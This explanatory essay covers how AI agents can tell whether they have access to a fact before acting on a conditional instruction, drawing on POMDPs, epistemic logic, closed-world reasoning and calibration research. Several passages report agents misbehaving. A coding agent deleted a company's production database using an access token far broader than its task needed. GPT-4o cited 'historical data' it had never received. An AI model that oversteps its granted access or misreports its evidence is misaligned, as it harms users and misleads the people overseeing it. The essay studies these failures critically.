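# Whether an AI system can know what it cannot verify, and what follows for agents that act on conditions

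## What it means for an AI system to lack access to a fact

An AI agent is a computer system that acts through software tools as well as writing text, for example by running commands on a server or operating machinery. Today it is usually built around a large language model. People often give agents conditional instructions, such as "refund the customer if the payment went through" or "delete the old files if a backup exists". These instructions make an action depend on a fact, the *condition*, and usually leave out how the agent should find out whether the condition holds. Sometimes the agent has no way to find out, and a language model in that position can still produce a confident answer and act on it.

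Suppose a grower puts an agent in charge of a greenhouse and tells it to open the roof vent if the inside temperature is above 30 °C. The agent can read a thermometer and move the vent. The temperature is part of the *state*, which is how the world is at a given moment, whether or not the agent can see it. An *observation* is anything the agent receives about the state, such as a thermometer reading or a remark by the grower. The agent has *access* to the temperature if it has, or can get, an observation that bears on it.

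### How a fact reaches the model

The model cannot read the thermometer directly. To get a reading, it writes a *tool call*, a request in text, and the software around the model, the *harness*, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, built a small working version of this arrangement, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled an acrylic box of 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres containing a live plant, a 100-watt heater and a fan. Their harness read the temperature without a request from the model and put it into a prepared sentence, "The temperature now is". It sent GPT-4o that sentence with the question of how to set the heater and fan, so the model received the temperature only as text in a prompt.

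A fact can reach a model's output in four ways. One is training, in which developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) using a large body of text. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls what the weights hold parametric knowledge and warns that it can be incomplete or outdated. Training can supply the fact that greenhouses heat up in sunshine, but not this afternoon's temperature, because training ended before then.

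A fact can also reach the agent through the prompt. The grower's instruction includes the figure 30 °C, but only as a threshold, so the agent can't learn from it how warm the greenhouse is. If the grower adds "it's stifling in here", the agent has a rough observation.

The input also includes earlier turns of the exchange, which the harness sends again with each request. These contain old readings and the model's own sentences. If the model wrote at noon that the greenhouse was hot, without having checked, that sentence is part of the input at one o'clock but is still a guess. Harnesses differ in how much of the past they send. In *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026), language models ran four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. With each call, the harness sent the model its task, the available tools, a short summary of the current state, the last six turns in full, and a 2,000-character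 notebook in which the model could leave notes for itself. An older reading reached the model only if the summary or notebook preserved it, or if the model asked for it again.

Tool results are the last route, and for the present temperature they are normally the one that matters.

Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, put the arrangement into a formula. At step $t$ the agent chooses its next action on the basis of a context

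$$c_t = (\tau, a_0, o_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where $\tau$ is the task, each $a_i$ is an earlier action and each $o_i$ is the observation that came back after it. The state of the greenhouse at step $t$ is not on the list. It can influence the choice only by way of something in $c_t$, while the weights contribute whatever training left in them. A person standing in the greenhouse would feel the heat without asking. The model either has the characters "31.4" in its context or it doesn't.

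A language model's output can look the same whether or not the model has access to the fact it states. The model uses its weights and context to compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, and repeats. Nothing in this procedure labels the text with its source. The model can write "The inside temperature is 31.4 °C, so I am opening the vent" after a reading from that minute, a reading from hours earlier, or no reading at all.

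Rasheed and colleagues report two runs in which they told GPT-4o to consult a database of an earlier experiment before choosing its settings. In one run, the model retrieved the old temperatures and heater settings, chose a heater level of about 30%, and cited past experiments as its reason. In the other, it retrieved the earlier experiment's start and end times, but its query for the measurements failed. The model then set the heater to 75%, switched on the fan, and cited "historical data" it had never received. Two hand-picked runs of a 2024 model cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that a model's claim to have used evidence is not proof that it had any.

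To find out where a model's statement came from, researchers compare it with the input. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) defines contextual knowledge as content that the input entails, and parametric knowledge as everything else in the output. The word "knowledge" is used loosely here, since an invented temperature of 31.4 °C would also count as parametric knowledge. But the test requires only the input and the output.

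### "Is it above 30 °C?" and "Do I have a reading?"

This comparison of texts shows that an agent acting on a condition needs to separate whether the greenhouse is above 30 °C from whether it has a reading. The model can often answer the second question from its context, by checking whether there is a result from the thermometer, whether the call returned a number or an error, and what time the result carries. An agent that cannot say anything useful about the temperature may therefore still be well placed to say that it has no reading. Rasheed and colleagues remark that in the failed run on the miniature greenhouse, a quick look at the retrieved evidence beside the rationale was enough to expose the failure.

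Models do not reliably make use of this. Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini from each of two benchmarks, AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications, and ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks in text. For each run, they checked whether the information required for the failed action was in the context when the agent acted. In 11 of the 30 AppWorld runs, the information had never entered the context, and in 10 it was there but the agent acted against it. On ALFWorld, the figures were 8 and 20. In one pattern of the first kind, the agent deletes a payment card from one application and assumes that no other application has stored it. The greenhouse agent would fail in the first way if it opened the vent without calling the thermometer, and in the second if it opened the vent despite a reading of 24 °C in the log.

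The samples are small, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the AppWorld failures. The samples also contain only failures, so they can show how failures divide but not how often they occur. Still, the second group suggests that adding more sensors may not solve the problem.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes a related test of whether an agent notices that its last action changed nothing. The agent can see that its surroundings are unchanged, so no fact is hidden from it. It scores 2 if its reasoning recognises the failure and it adjusts, 1 if it merely behaves appropriately, for instance by trying again, and 0 if it carries on as if the action had worked.

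An agent that searches its context can confirm that a reading arrived, but not that it was correct. If the harness trims old turns, the agent may also have taken a reading that no longer appears in the context.

### Four situations

To *verify* a claim is to make a new observation that would come out differently if the claim were false. Querying a working thermometer verifies that the greenhouse is above 30 °C. Rereading an earlier sentence does not, and neither does asking the model whether it is sure, because its answer does not depend on the temperature. Using this definition, we can distinguish four situations that people often describe with the same phrase, "the model doesn't know."

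Sometimes **the model can recall the fact, but with doubt**. For example, the grower asks what temperature starts to harm tomato flowers. Horticulture texts cover this, and a model may reproduce the figure correctly or give the one for another crop. The doubt is about whether the model has remembered the figure correctly, and its answer can include a level of confidence.

In other cases, **the agent can check the fact**. For example, at two o'clock the agent has no temperature reading in its context, but the thermometer works. The agent could estimate the temperature from the season and the hour, perhaps accurately, but it doesn't need to because it can get a reading with one tool call.

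An agent may also lack access to a fact because **it cannot check the fact with the tools it has**. Suppose the thermometer returns an error, there is no second instrument, and the grower is not answering messages. The agent cannot work out the temperature by reasoning longer, although anyone who walked in could read it from the dial on the wall. Ding and Feng ran a simulated experiment that varied only the agent's access. Sensors recorded the climate every five minutes in every run. In one version the agent could read any of those records at any time, and in the other it saw only the totals for each crop once the crop had closed.

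Finally, **a reading exists but is old or false**. Suppose the log shows 31.4 °C at eleven o'clock, but it is now four and clouds have come over. A reading like this, true when taken but perhaps no longer true, is a *stale reading*, and its timestamp can show that it is old. A false reading is harder to detect. A probe hanging in direct sun may show 34 °C when the air is at 27 °C, and an agent that checks whether it has a current reading will correctly conclude that it does. Still, some trust in instruments is unavoidable. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Claude models should behave, allows Claude to trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, and asks for more scepticism towards unreliable websites.

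### Calibration and abstention

We can judge a model's stated confidence by its *calibration*, or how closely that confidence matches how often its claims are true. Suppose that at eight each morning the greenhouse agent forecasts, with 80% confidence, that the inside temperature will be above 30 °C at noon. These forecasts are calibrated if about 80% of them turn out true.

| Day | Stated confidence | Temperature at noon | Above 30 °C? |
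|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 31.2 °C | Yes |
| 2 | 80% | 33.0 °C | Yes |
| 3 | 80% | 28.4 °C | No |
| 4 | 80% | 30.9 °C | Yes |
| 5 | 80% | 32.1 °C | Yes |
| 6 | 80% | 31.7 °C | Yes |
| 7 | 80% | 34.3 °C | Yes |
| 8 | 80% | 26.9 °C | No |
| 9 | 80% | 30.6 °C | Yes |
| 10 | 80% | 32.8 °C | Yes |

Eight of the ten forecasts came true, which matches the agent's stated confidence of 80%. Had the agent claimed 95% each morning, the same results would suggest overconfidence. But ten forecasts are weak evidence. If each has an independent 80% chance of coming true, exactly eight will do so only about 30% of the time, so measuring calibration reliably takes far more than ten.

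The table also shows why calibration is no substitute for access. The agent gave the same 80% every day, which was correct on average but did not help identify the two cool days, 3 and 8. Reading the thermometer at noon would have identified them.

*Abstention* means declining to answer or act because the grounds are insufficient, and saying so. For question answering, *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts both "I don't know" and replies that point out what is wrong with the question, but not replies that answer the question as written without adequate caveats. In the greenhouse example, an agent abstains if it reports, "The thermometer is returning an error, so I have left the vent closed; please check." Leaving the vent closed without reporting it does not count as abstention, and is worse because nobody learns that the condition went unchecked.

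An agent can also abstain too much. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses two measures: the abstention rate, which is the share of queries calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate, which is the share of answerable queries on which it abstains. An agent that always abstained would score 100% on both, the best possible result on the first and the worst on the second. It would never open the vent, and the plants would overheat. Anthropic's document similarly warns that an unhelpful response from its own models is never automatically the safe one.

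### Why a wrong assumption costs more in an agent

If a chatbot wrongly tells the grower that the greenhouse is at 31 °C, the grower can check the thermometer before acting. An agent that makes the same mistake opens the vent itself. On a frosty night this could kill the seedlings, and closing the vent again would not bring them back. Jiang and colleagues observe that "write" actions, which change the state of the environment, such as placing an order or deleting emails, are typically irreversible and largely determine whether a task succeeds. In *SlowLab*, a crop occupies its compartment for 180 days, and an agent that stops it early loses the whole crop.

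In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* relates, from the founder's account, that the agent met a credentials problem in a staging environment (a copy for trying out changes) and tried to fix it with an access token that had far broader permissions than its purpose required. One call deleted the storage volume that held both the database and its backups. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that this took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had made assumptions without verification. That statement should be treated with some caution, because it is more text from the same agent and not a direct record of what happened inside the model. The infrastructure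 also contributed to the damage, since, as Techzine notes, the deletion required no confirmation.

Later steps also build on the wrong assumption. In July 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI had destroyed his files after he asked it to move a folder's contents into a new folder. A report in the database traces the loss to the command that should have created the new folder. The command failed, and the assistant did not detect the failure. It then ran the move commands, which would have been harmless if the folder had existed but instead overwrote all but one of the files.

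An agent can also believe that an action failed when it succeeded. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with actions that take effect even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. Suppose the greenhouse agent orders the vent to open by a further 20%, and the vent opens but the confirmation is lost. If the agent assumes the order failed and repeats it, the vent will end up 40% further open than before. The agent therefore has to check the vent's position before repeating the order.

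## What an agent can and cannot know from its own observations

An agent that has lost the confirmation of an order has to check the vent because the messages it received are consistent with the vent being open or closed. Engineers had mathematics for this problem long before language models existed. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, studied the control of systems whose state the controller knows only in part. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* uses the example of machine maintenance, in which the controller cannot look inside the machine and has to rely on outputs that are only probabilistically related to its internal condition.

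### Hidden states and belief states

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied these techniques to planning in artificial intelligence. Its opening example is a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but it can't be certain where it is because it sometimes overshoots a turn and some corridors look like corners to it.

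The model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$. $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability that the agent receives observation $o$ after action $a$ leads to $s'$. $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives $o$ but does not observe the state directly.

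If the robot chose its action from its latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. To do better it needs a memory, which in a POMDP is a *belief state* $b$ that assigns a probability to each possible state. If the robot remembered only the most probable state, it would act the same whether it was 51% or 99% sure of its position, although at 51% it should perhaps stop and read the signs on the wall.

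After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum adjusts the old belief for whatever may have changed since it was formed. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to the states in which this observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the greenhouse has only two states, hot (above 30 °C) and cool, and the agent begins with a belief of 40% in hot. Ten minutes pass, during which a hot greenhouse stays hot with probability 0.9 and a cool one becomes hot with probability 0.2. Before the agent looks at anything, its belief in hot is now 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48. It then calls the thermometer. When the greenhouse is hot, the thermometer shows more than 30 °C 95% of the time. When the greenhouse is cool it does so 10% of the time, because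 the sun sometimes falls on the probe. If the reading is above 30 °C, the new belief is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.48}{0.95 \times 0.48 + 0.10 \times 0.52} \approx 0.90.$$

A reading below 30 °C would have lowered the belief to about 0.05. If the agent takes no more readings, only the sum in the formula still applies, and the belief moves towards two-thirds whatever the last reading was.

An agent can also learn from not seeing something. Kaelbling and colleagues place an agent in a row of four squares. The third square contains a visible goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. The agent starts with equal belief in the three identical squares, then tries to move east twice and doesn't see the goal either time. Its belief that it is in the easternmost square rises from 33% to about 74%. The other two squares remain possible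 because either move may have failed.

A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the past that bears on the present state, so an agent that has one can discard its history. A language model instead has a history in its context, or as much of one as the harness sends. A belief state could in principle be computed from that history, but generating text does not require the model to compute one.

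Kaelbling and colleagues add that the belief state gives the true probabilities if the agent computes it from a correct model of the world, that is, from the right $T$ and $O$. This condition matters for false readings because the error rates of a greenhouse agent's thermometer, which are part of $O$, are usually a guess.

### When two states look the same

Take two states of the greenhouse, hot and cool, and suppose that every observation the agent could make is equally likely in both, whatever it does. Let $h_t = (a_0, o_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$ be the agent's history up to step $t$, and let $\pi(a \mid h)$ be its policy, meaning the probability that it takes action $a$ after history $h$. The probability of a history in state $s$ is

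$$P_s(h_t) = \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\; P_s(o_i \mid h_i, a_i).$$

The first factor does not depend on the state, because the agent can base its action only on its history. The second factor is, by assumption, the same for hot and cool. Each history therefore has the same probability in both states, and so does each action.

Suppose the agent must choose between opening the vent, which is right if the greenhouse is hot, and keeping it shut, which is right if it is cool. Let $p$ be the probability that it opens the vent, which is the same in both states. The agent errs with probability $1-p$ in the hot state and $p$ in the cool state, so the two error probabilities sum to 1. If the agent sometimes produces an invalid command that counts as wrong in either state, they sum to more than 1. Either way, at least one of them is 50% or higher.

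| Policy | Error when hot | Error when cool | Sum | Average error if 10% of days are hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never open | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Open one time in ten | 90% | 10% | 100% | 18% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Always open | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

As with the morning forecasts, an agent can do well on average without access to the temperature. The last column shows that never opening the vent is right nine times in ten but wrong on every hot day. Training can change $p$, and knowledge of the local climate can help to choose it, but neither can make $p$ larger on hot days than on cool ones. The proof holds however intelligent the agent is and however long it reasons, because $\pi$ can be any rule for turning histories into actions.

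An agent that relies on a thermometer stuck at 21 °C can't tell from the readings whether the air is at 18 °C or 36 °C. If it compares the reading with the threshold for opening the vent, it will keep the vent shut, which is right at 18 °C and wrong at 36 °C. Calling the thermometer again doesn't help, because every call returns 21 °C.

Repeated calls can even do harm. Suppose the agent uses the error rates above, treats each reading as independent and ignores any change in temperature between calls. Three readings below 30 °C then reduce its belief that it is hot from 48% to less than 0.02%. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the thermometer is broken. If the agent gives that possibility a probability of 2%, the same three readings leave it with a belief of about 2.5%, which is more than a hundred times higher and may justify checking another source. If the agent became certain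 that the thermometer was stuck, it would know that the readings were worthless but would still not know the temperature.

The bound also applies to instruments that are neither perfect nor useless, as most are. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the two states in the probability of any set of possible histories. The two error probabilities then sum to at least $1-d$. For one reading from the working thermometer, $d$ is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so they must sum to at least 0.15. An agent that opens the vent exactly when the reading is above 30 °C achieves this, with an error probability of 5% when the greenhouse is hot and 10% when it is cool. By taking more readings with independent errors, the agent could bring the sum towards zero. For the stuck thermometer, $d$ is zero however many readings the agent takes.

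### Checking and waiting

The bound depends on the agent having only two options. If it can also wait, and does so with probability $w$, the probabilities of wrongly opening and wrongly staying shut sum to $1-w$. An agent that always waits makes neither error, but if the greenhouse is at 36 °C, the plants keep overheating while it waits. The agent also waits with the same probability in both states, so it can't wait only on the days when waiting does no damage.

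A check can help the agent distinguish two states that otherwise produce the same observations, but only if the probabilities of its results differ between them. A second thermometer in another corner would work, and so would asking someone standing in the greenhouse.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with the tiger problem. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. With no information, opening a door yields (10 − 100)/2 = −45 points on average, so listening is far better. If only one action remains, listening is the best choice whenever the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is between 10% and 90%. With plenty of time, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the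 tiger two more times on one side than on the other, at which point it is about 97% sure where the tiger is.

If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five instead of two before it opens a door. At 50%, listening would give no information, and the agent would stay at even odds. Listening loses 1 point each time, while opening a door at even odds would lose 45 on average, so the agent should never open one. A stuck thermometer also gives no information, and an agent that treated its readings as evidence would make the mistake of opening a door.

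POMDPs make no formal distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because most actions do some of both. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves forward and discovers from the crash that it has reached a dead end. The greenhouse agent could run a gentler test by opening the vent a little on a cold day. If the reading did not move, the agent would have reason to suspect the thermometer. Whether the test is worth running depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

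### Knowing that one does not know

Waiting and checking are useful only if the agent recognises that it needs them. Philosophers have studied this under the name of introspection, using epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out its usual interpretation in *Knowledge and Belief* in 1962. An agent knows a proposition if the proposition is true in every possible world compatible with what the agent knows. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), $K_a\varphi$ means that agent $a$ knows $\varphi$, and

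$$w \vDash K_a\varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad w' \vDash \varphi \text{ for all } w' \text{ such that } wR_aw'.$$

The left side means that $K_a\varphi$ is true in world $w$, and $wR_aw'$ means that an agent in $w$ cannot rule out $w'$.

In the encyclopedia's example, Zoe can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard has a hen that never stops clucking, and it may have a dog, which never barks. Zoe knows there is a hen, because there is one in every world she cannot rule out. She does not know whether there is a dog, and she knows that she does not know, because she would be just as ignorant in each of those worlds.

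Two principles generalise from cases like hers. *Positive introspection*, which logicians call axiom 4, is the principle that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it ($K_a\varphi \rightarrow K_aK_a\varphi$). *Negative introspection*, or axiom 5, is the principle that if an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not ($\neg K_a\varphi \rightarrow K_a\neg K_a\varphi$). *Epistemic logic* (2009) explains that Hintikka's own system is a reading of the modal logic S4, which includes the first principle but not the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the first principle as a matter of continuing discussion.

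The computer scientist Robert Moore accepted positive introspection because planning seemed to require it. *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (Moore 1980) describes an agent that needs to know two facts before it can act. It already knows the first and can find out the second. To see that its plan will work, the agent has to infer that it will know both facts after finding out the second, and to infer this it must already know that it knows the first.

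Moore rejected negative introspection, and his argument applies directly to false readings. If John believes something false, he does not know it, because nobody can know what is false. But he is very unlikely to know that he doesn't know it, since he thinks it is true.

Negative introspection fails in a model with two worlds. In the first world, the probe works and shows 34 °C, and the air is at 34 °C. In the second, the probe hangs in the sun and shows 34 °C while the air is at 27 °C. Suppose that a working instrument gives knowledge. Then in the first world the agent knows that the greenhouse is above 30 °C and has ruled out the second world. In the second world it doesn't know that the greenhouse is above 30 °C, because the air is only at 27 °C. To know that it doesn't know, it would have to be ignorant in every world it cannot rule out, but it cannot rule out the first world, where it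 does know. Positive introspection still holds in both worlds.

Someone could object that the agent has the same reading in both worlds, so in the first it has not ruled out the second. This is the *indistinguishability* interpretation, which is common in economics and computer science. On this view, if an agent cannot tell a first world from a second, it cannot tell the second from the first, and both introspection principles hold. But the agent then does not know the temperature even when the thermometer works. It can know that it does not know, but the same is true of nearly every fact it gets from an instrument, so this would not help it decide when to open the vent. The encyclopedia calls the requirements of this interpretation very stringent.

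Under both interpretations, an agent with its full context can know that it has no thermometer reading, because a context without one differs from a context with one. A true reading of 34 °C and a false one can leave identical contexts, in which case the agent needs another observation, such as a conflicting reading from a second instrument, to detect the false one.

*Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* contrasts two definitions of what it means for a machine to know a fact. Under the first, a machine knows a fact if its state contains a sentence expressing that fact, or sentences that imply it. Under the second, called the situated-automata approach, knowledge is a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its environment over time. If the greenhouse is at 21 °C and the thermometer is stuck at 21 °C, the agent's context contains a true sentence about the temperature,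 so the agent knows the temperature under the first definition. It does not know it under the second, because the context would contain the same sentence at any other temperature. For the same reason, calling the stuck thermometer does not verify the temperature.

### Knowledge as a precondition for acting

Under the possible-worlds definition, an agent that is certain to follow a conditional instruction correctly must know that the condition holds whenever it acts. Suppose an agent never opens the vent when the greenhouse is at 30 °C or below. Any context in which it might open the vent then occurs only when the greenhouse is above 30 °C, so by the definition, an agent in that context knows that the condition holds. An agent that acts without this knowledge will get the instruction wrong in some state that its observations allow.

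Early AI planners did not represent this requirement. Moore observed in 1980 that nearly all of them assumed complete knowledge of the situation. STRIPS, one of the best known, listed each action's preconditions, the facts that might stop being true after it, and the facts that became true. To push an object from one place to another, for example, the robot and the object both had to be in the first place, but the preconditions included nothing about what the robot knew.

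Moore's counterexample was opening a safe. Any able-bodied person can make the necessary movements, which are just turning a dial to certain numbers, but a person who doesn't know the combination can't open the safe in any useful sense. Moore proposed that to use an action to reach a goal, an agent has to know which action it is. This general rule avoids the need for a separate knowledge precondition for each action, such as knowing the combination to open a safe, the number to make a telephone call, or the destination to push a block there.

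A wrong combination leaves the safe closed, so an agent that doesn't know the combination is protected from opening it by mistake. But the agent can open the vent without knowing the temperature, because it knows which command to send and the vent opens as easily at 12 °C as at 34 °C. Only the instruction makes opening the vent conditional on temperature, so the agent or the software around it has to ensure that the temperature is known first.

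Moore also analysed how an action can produce knowledge. His example is litmus paper, which turns red in acid and blue in an alkaline solution. To learn anything about the solution, the agent has to know that the test took place, what colour resulted, and how the colour depends on the acidity. Someone who just finds a red strip on the table doesn't know what it was dipped in.

Each of these requirements can fail in the greenhouse. If a number in the notebook has no source or time, the agent cannot tell which thermometer it came from or when it was taken, as with the strip on the table. If the call times out, there is no result. If the thermometer is stuck, the agent is wrong about how the result depends on the temperature, and this failure is the hardest of the three for it to notice.

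*A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1985) holds that a planning agent has to consider whether it has the information its plan requires, and how it could obtain what it lacks. *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans* (Morgenstern, 1987) returned to the same problem. A later planner, CNLP, implemented a simple version of this idea. As Kaelbling and colleagues describe it, each proposition could be true, false or unknown, and an action's preconditions could refer to the unknown value. A greenhouse planner of this type could have one rule to read the thermometer when "above 30 °C" is unknown, and another to open the vent only when it is true.

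Kaelbling and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The designer has to know in advance which facts the agent will and won't know, and the three values can't represent degrees of belief. Someone who is fairly sure of a lock's combination might sensibly try it before looking it up. A POMDP can represent that partial confidence because its beliefs are probabilities. But for a vent that could kill the seedlings, a plain "unknown" may be more useful, because an agent could more easily treat a high probability as "true".

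### Treating what is not recorded as false

Many computer systems have no value for "unknown". Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the name *closed-world assumption* to the rule that "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false". In his example, a clerk who finds no entry in an airline database for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that there is no such flight. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing entry does not show whether the flight exists, so the database has to list negative facts if anyone is to rely on them.

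Reiter illustrated the difference between closed-world and open-world systems with four teachers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a table in which *a* and *b* teach student *B*. If a user asks who does not teach *B*, a closed-world system returns *c* and *d*, while an open-world system returns nobody, because the table never states that *c* and *d* do not teach *B*. Most people would want the closed-world answer. The closed-world assumption also saves a lot of space, since negative facts far outnumber positive ones in most domains.

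The assumption is safe, as Reiter stressed, only if the record has no gaps. An airline knows all its own flights, but a greenhouse agent's log is incomplete, and the effect of treating it as complete depends on how the grower words the instruction. If the agent is told to open the vent *if* the temperature is above 30 °C, it will keep the vent shut when the log has no readings. If it is told to open the vent *unless* there is frost outside, it will open the vent when the log has no frost reports. The agent is equally ignorant in both cases, but in the second it can kill the plants. Jiang and colleagues observed an agent make the second type of inference when it deleted a payment card on the assumption that no other application had stored it.

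Reiter also found that the assumption can contradict the record it starts from. Suppose the log shows that one of two vents is open but not which one. The agent cannot prove that the left vent is open, so it concludes that the left vent is closed, and it concludes the same about the right vent. Together, these conclusions contradict the log. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in Horn databases, a large class whose rules exclude such either-or statements, but notes in ordinary language often contain them.

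Using probabilities does not entirely remove the problem. A POMDP begins with a list of possible states, and if an agent assigns zero probability to a broken thermometer, no later observation will raise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that standard epistemic logic also starts from a fixed set of basic propositions, so it leaves out the case in which the agent has not thought of something.

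### Whether humans face the same limit

One fair objection is that people are no better off. A grower who reads the same stuck probe on a phone will also leave the vent shut at 36 °C. The two-state argument applies to any way of turning observations into actions, including a person's, and philosophers worried about undetectable error long before there were computers. In *Where's the bridge*, Hendricks and Symons (2012) present epistemic logic partly as a way to examine the available replies to a sceptic, and they treat saying which scenarios are compatible with what someone knows as equivalent to defining knowledge.

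The objection is right about undetectable false readings. Acting on one does not show that a model has a defect peculiar to language models. Requiring an agent to rule out every conceivable fault before acting would also be unreasonable, because no person could meet that standard and an agent held to it would never open the vent.

But the limit depends on which observations are available, and a person often has more of them. Two states that produce the same reading on one probe can feel different to someone standing in the greenhouse, who would notice the heat and the wilting leaves without having planned to check for either. The agent has only the channels that somebody connected to it, so when it replaces the person, it may be unable to distinguish states that the person could easily tell apart.

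The limit also does not excuse errors that the agent could have avoided by using its observations. An error message from the thermometer is an observation, and so is a timestamp from five hours ago. A model that opens the vent after an error message has failed to use an observation it had. In many of the failed runs that Jiang and colleagues examined, the agent acted against information already in its context. Epistemic logic would not predict this, because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Moore thought this assumption too strong even for people and proposed making it only where there is no evidence against it, but for language models there is such evidence.

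## How a model's confidence relates to what it knows

An agent with a belief state has a number for its confidence that the greenhouse is hot, but a language model has no such number that a developer can look up. Researchers infer the model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to words, the percentages it writes, the agreement among its repeated answers, or its activations, which are the internal numbers it computes while producing each word.

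### Four ways to read confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If a prompt asks whether 35 °C harms tomato flowers and offers the options "(A) yes" and "(B) no", the model's probability for "A" is its confidence in a yes. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether such probabilities were calibrated in T5, BART and GPT-2, three models of the time, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no".

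In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included a few solved examples. The largest models were close to perfectly calibrated.

These results depended on the format. With lettered options, each answer is a single token. In free text, the model splits its probability for one answer among "Washington", "George Washington" and every other wording, so a low probability may only mean that the answer can be worded in many ways. Accuracy and calibration also fell when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. An agent that should sometimes conclude that none of its options has support may make the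 same mistake.

Further training can also distort the probabilities. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, looked badly miscalibrated. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this by raising the sampling temperature to 2.5, which spreads the probability more evenly over the options. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that such a simple adjustment could not correct.

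To apply token probabilities to free text, the researchers had the model write an answer and then asked it, in a second prompt, whether that answer was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true" is called P(True). Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct much more often than the model's answers overall.

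A developer can also ask the model for a percentage, which requires no access to its internals. But an answer such as "80%" is generated text, and it is not guaranteed to match the model's token probabilities or its accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues tried asking "With what confidence could you answer this question?", with answers in steps of 10%. They hoped this would carry over to new kinds of question, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and turned to another method.

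Agreement between answers is a third source. The developer asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and counts how many answers match. If nine out of ten answers give the same temperature as harmful to tomato flowers, the model probably did not pick it at random. But a model that has learned a wrong figure will repeat it just as consistently. Agreement can also be low because a question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks a number at random from that range will be right about three times in four, but its answers will rarely agree.

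The last method is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and returns a probability. Kadavath and colleagues trained such a classifier to predict whether the model could answer a question, before it had proposed an answer. They called the output P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target, so a question with 20 correct answers had a target of 67%. They adjusted the whole model during this training, so P(IK) does not purely reflect what the model's activations contained beforehand.

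On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated. It scored a question the model could answer above one it could not about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a story-completion task, the figure was only 61%, but it rose to 85% when the training included that task. A probe can therefore work well on the kinds of questions it was trained on and badly on others. The same is true of probes that detect other things, such as whether an image is missing from the input.

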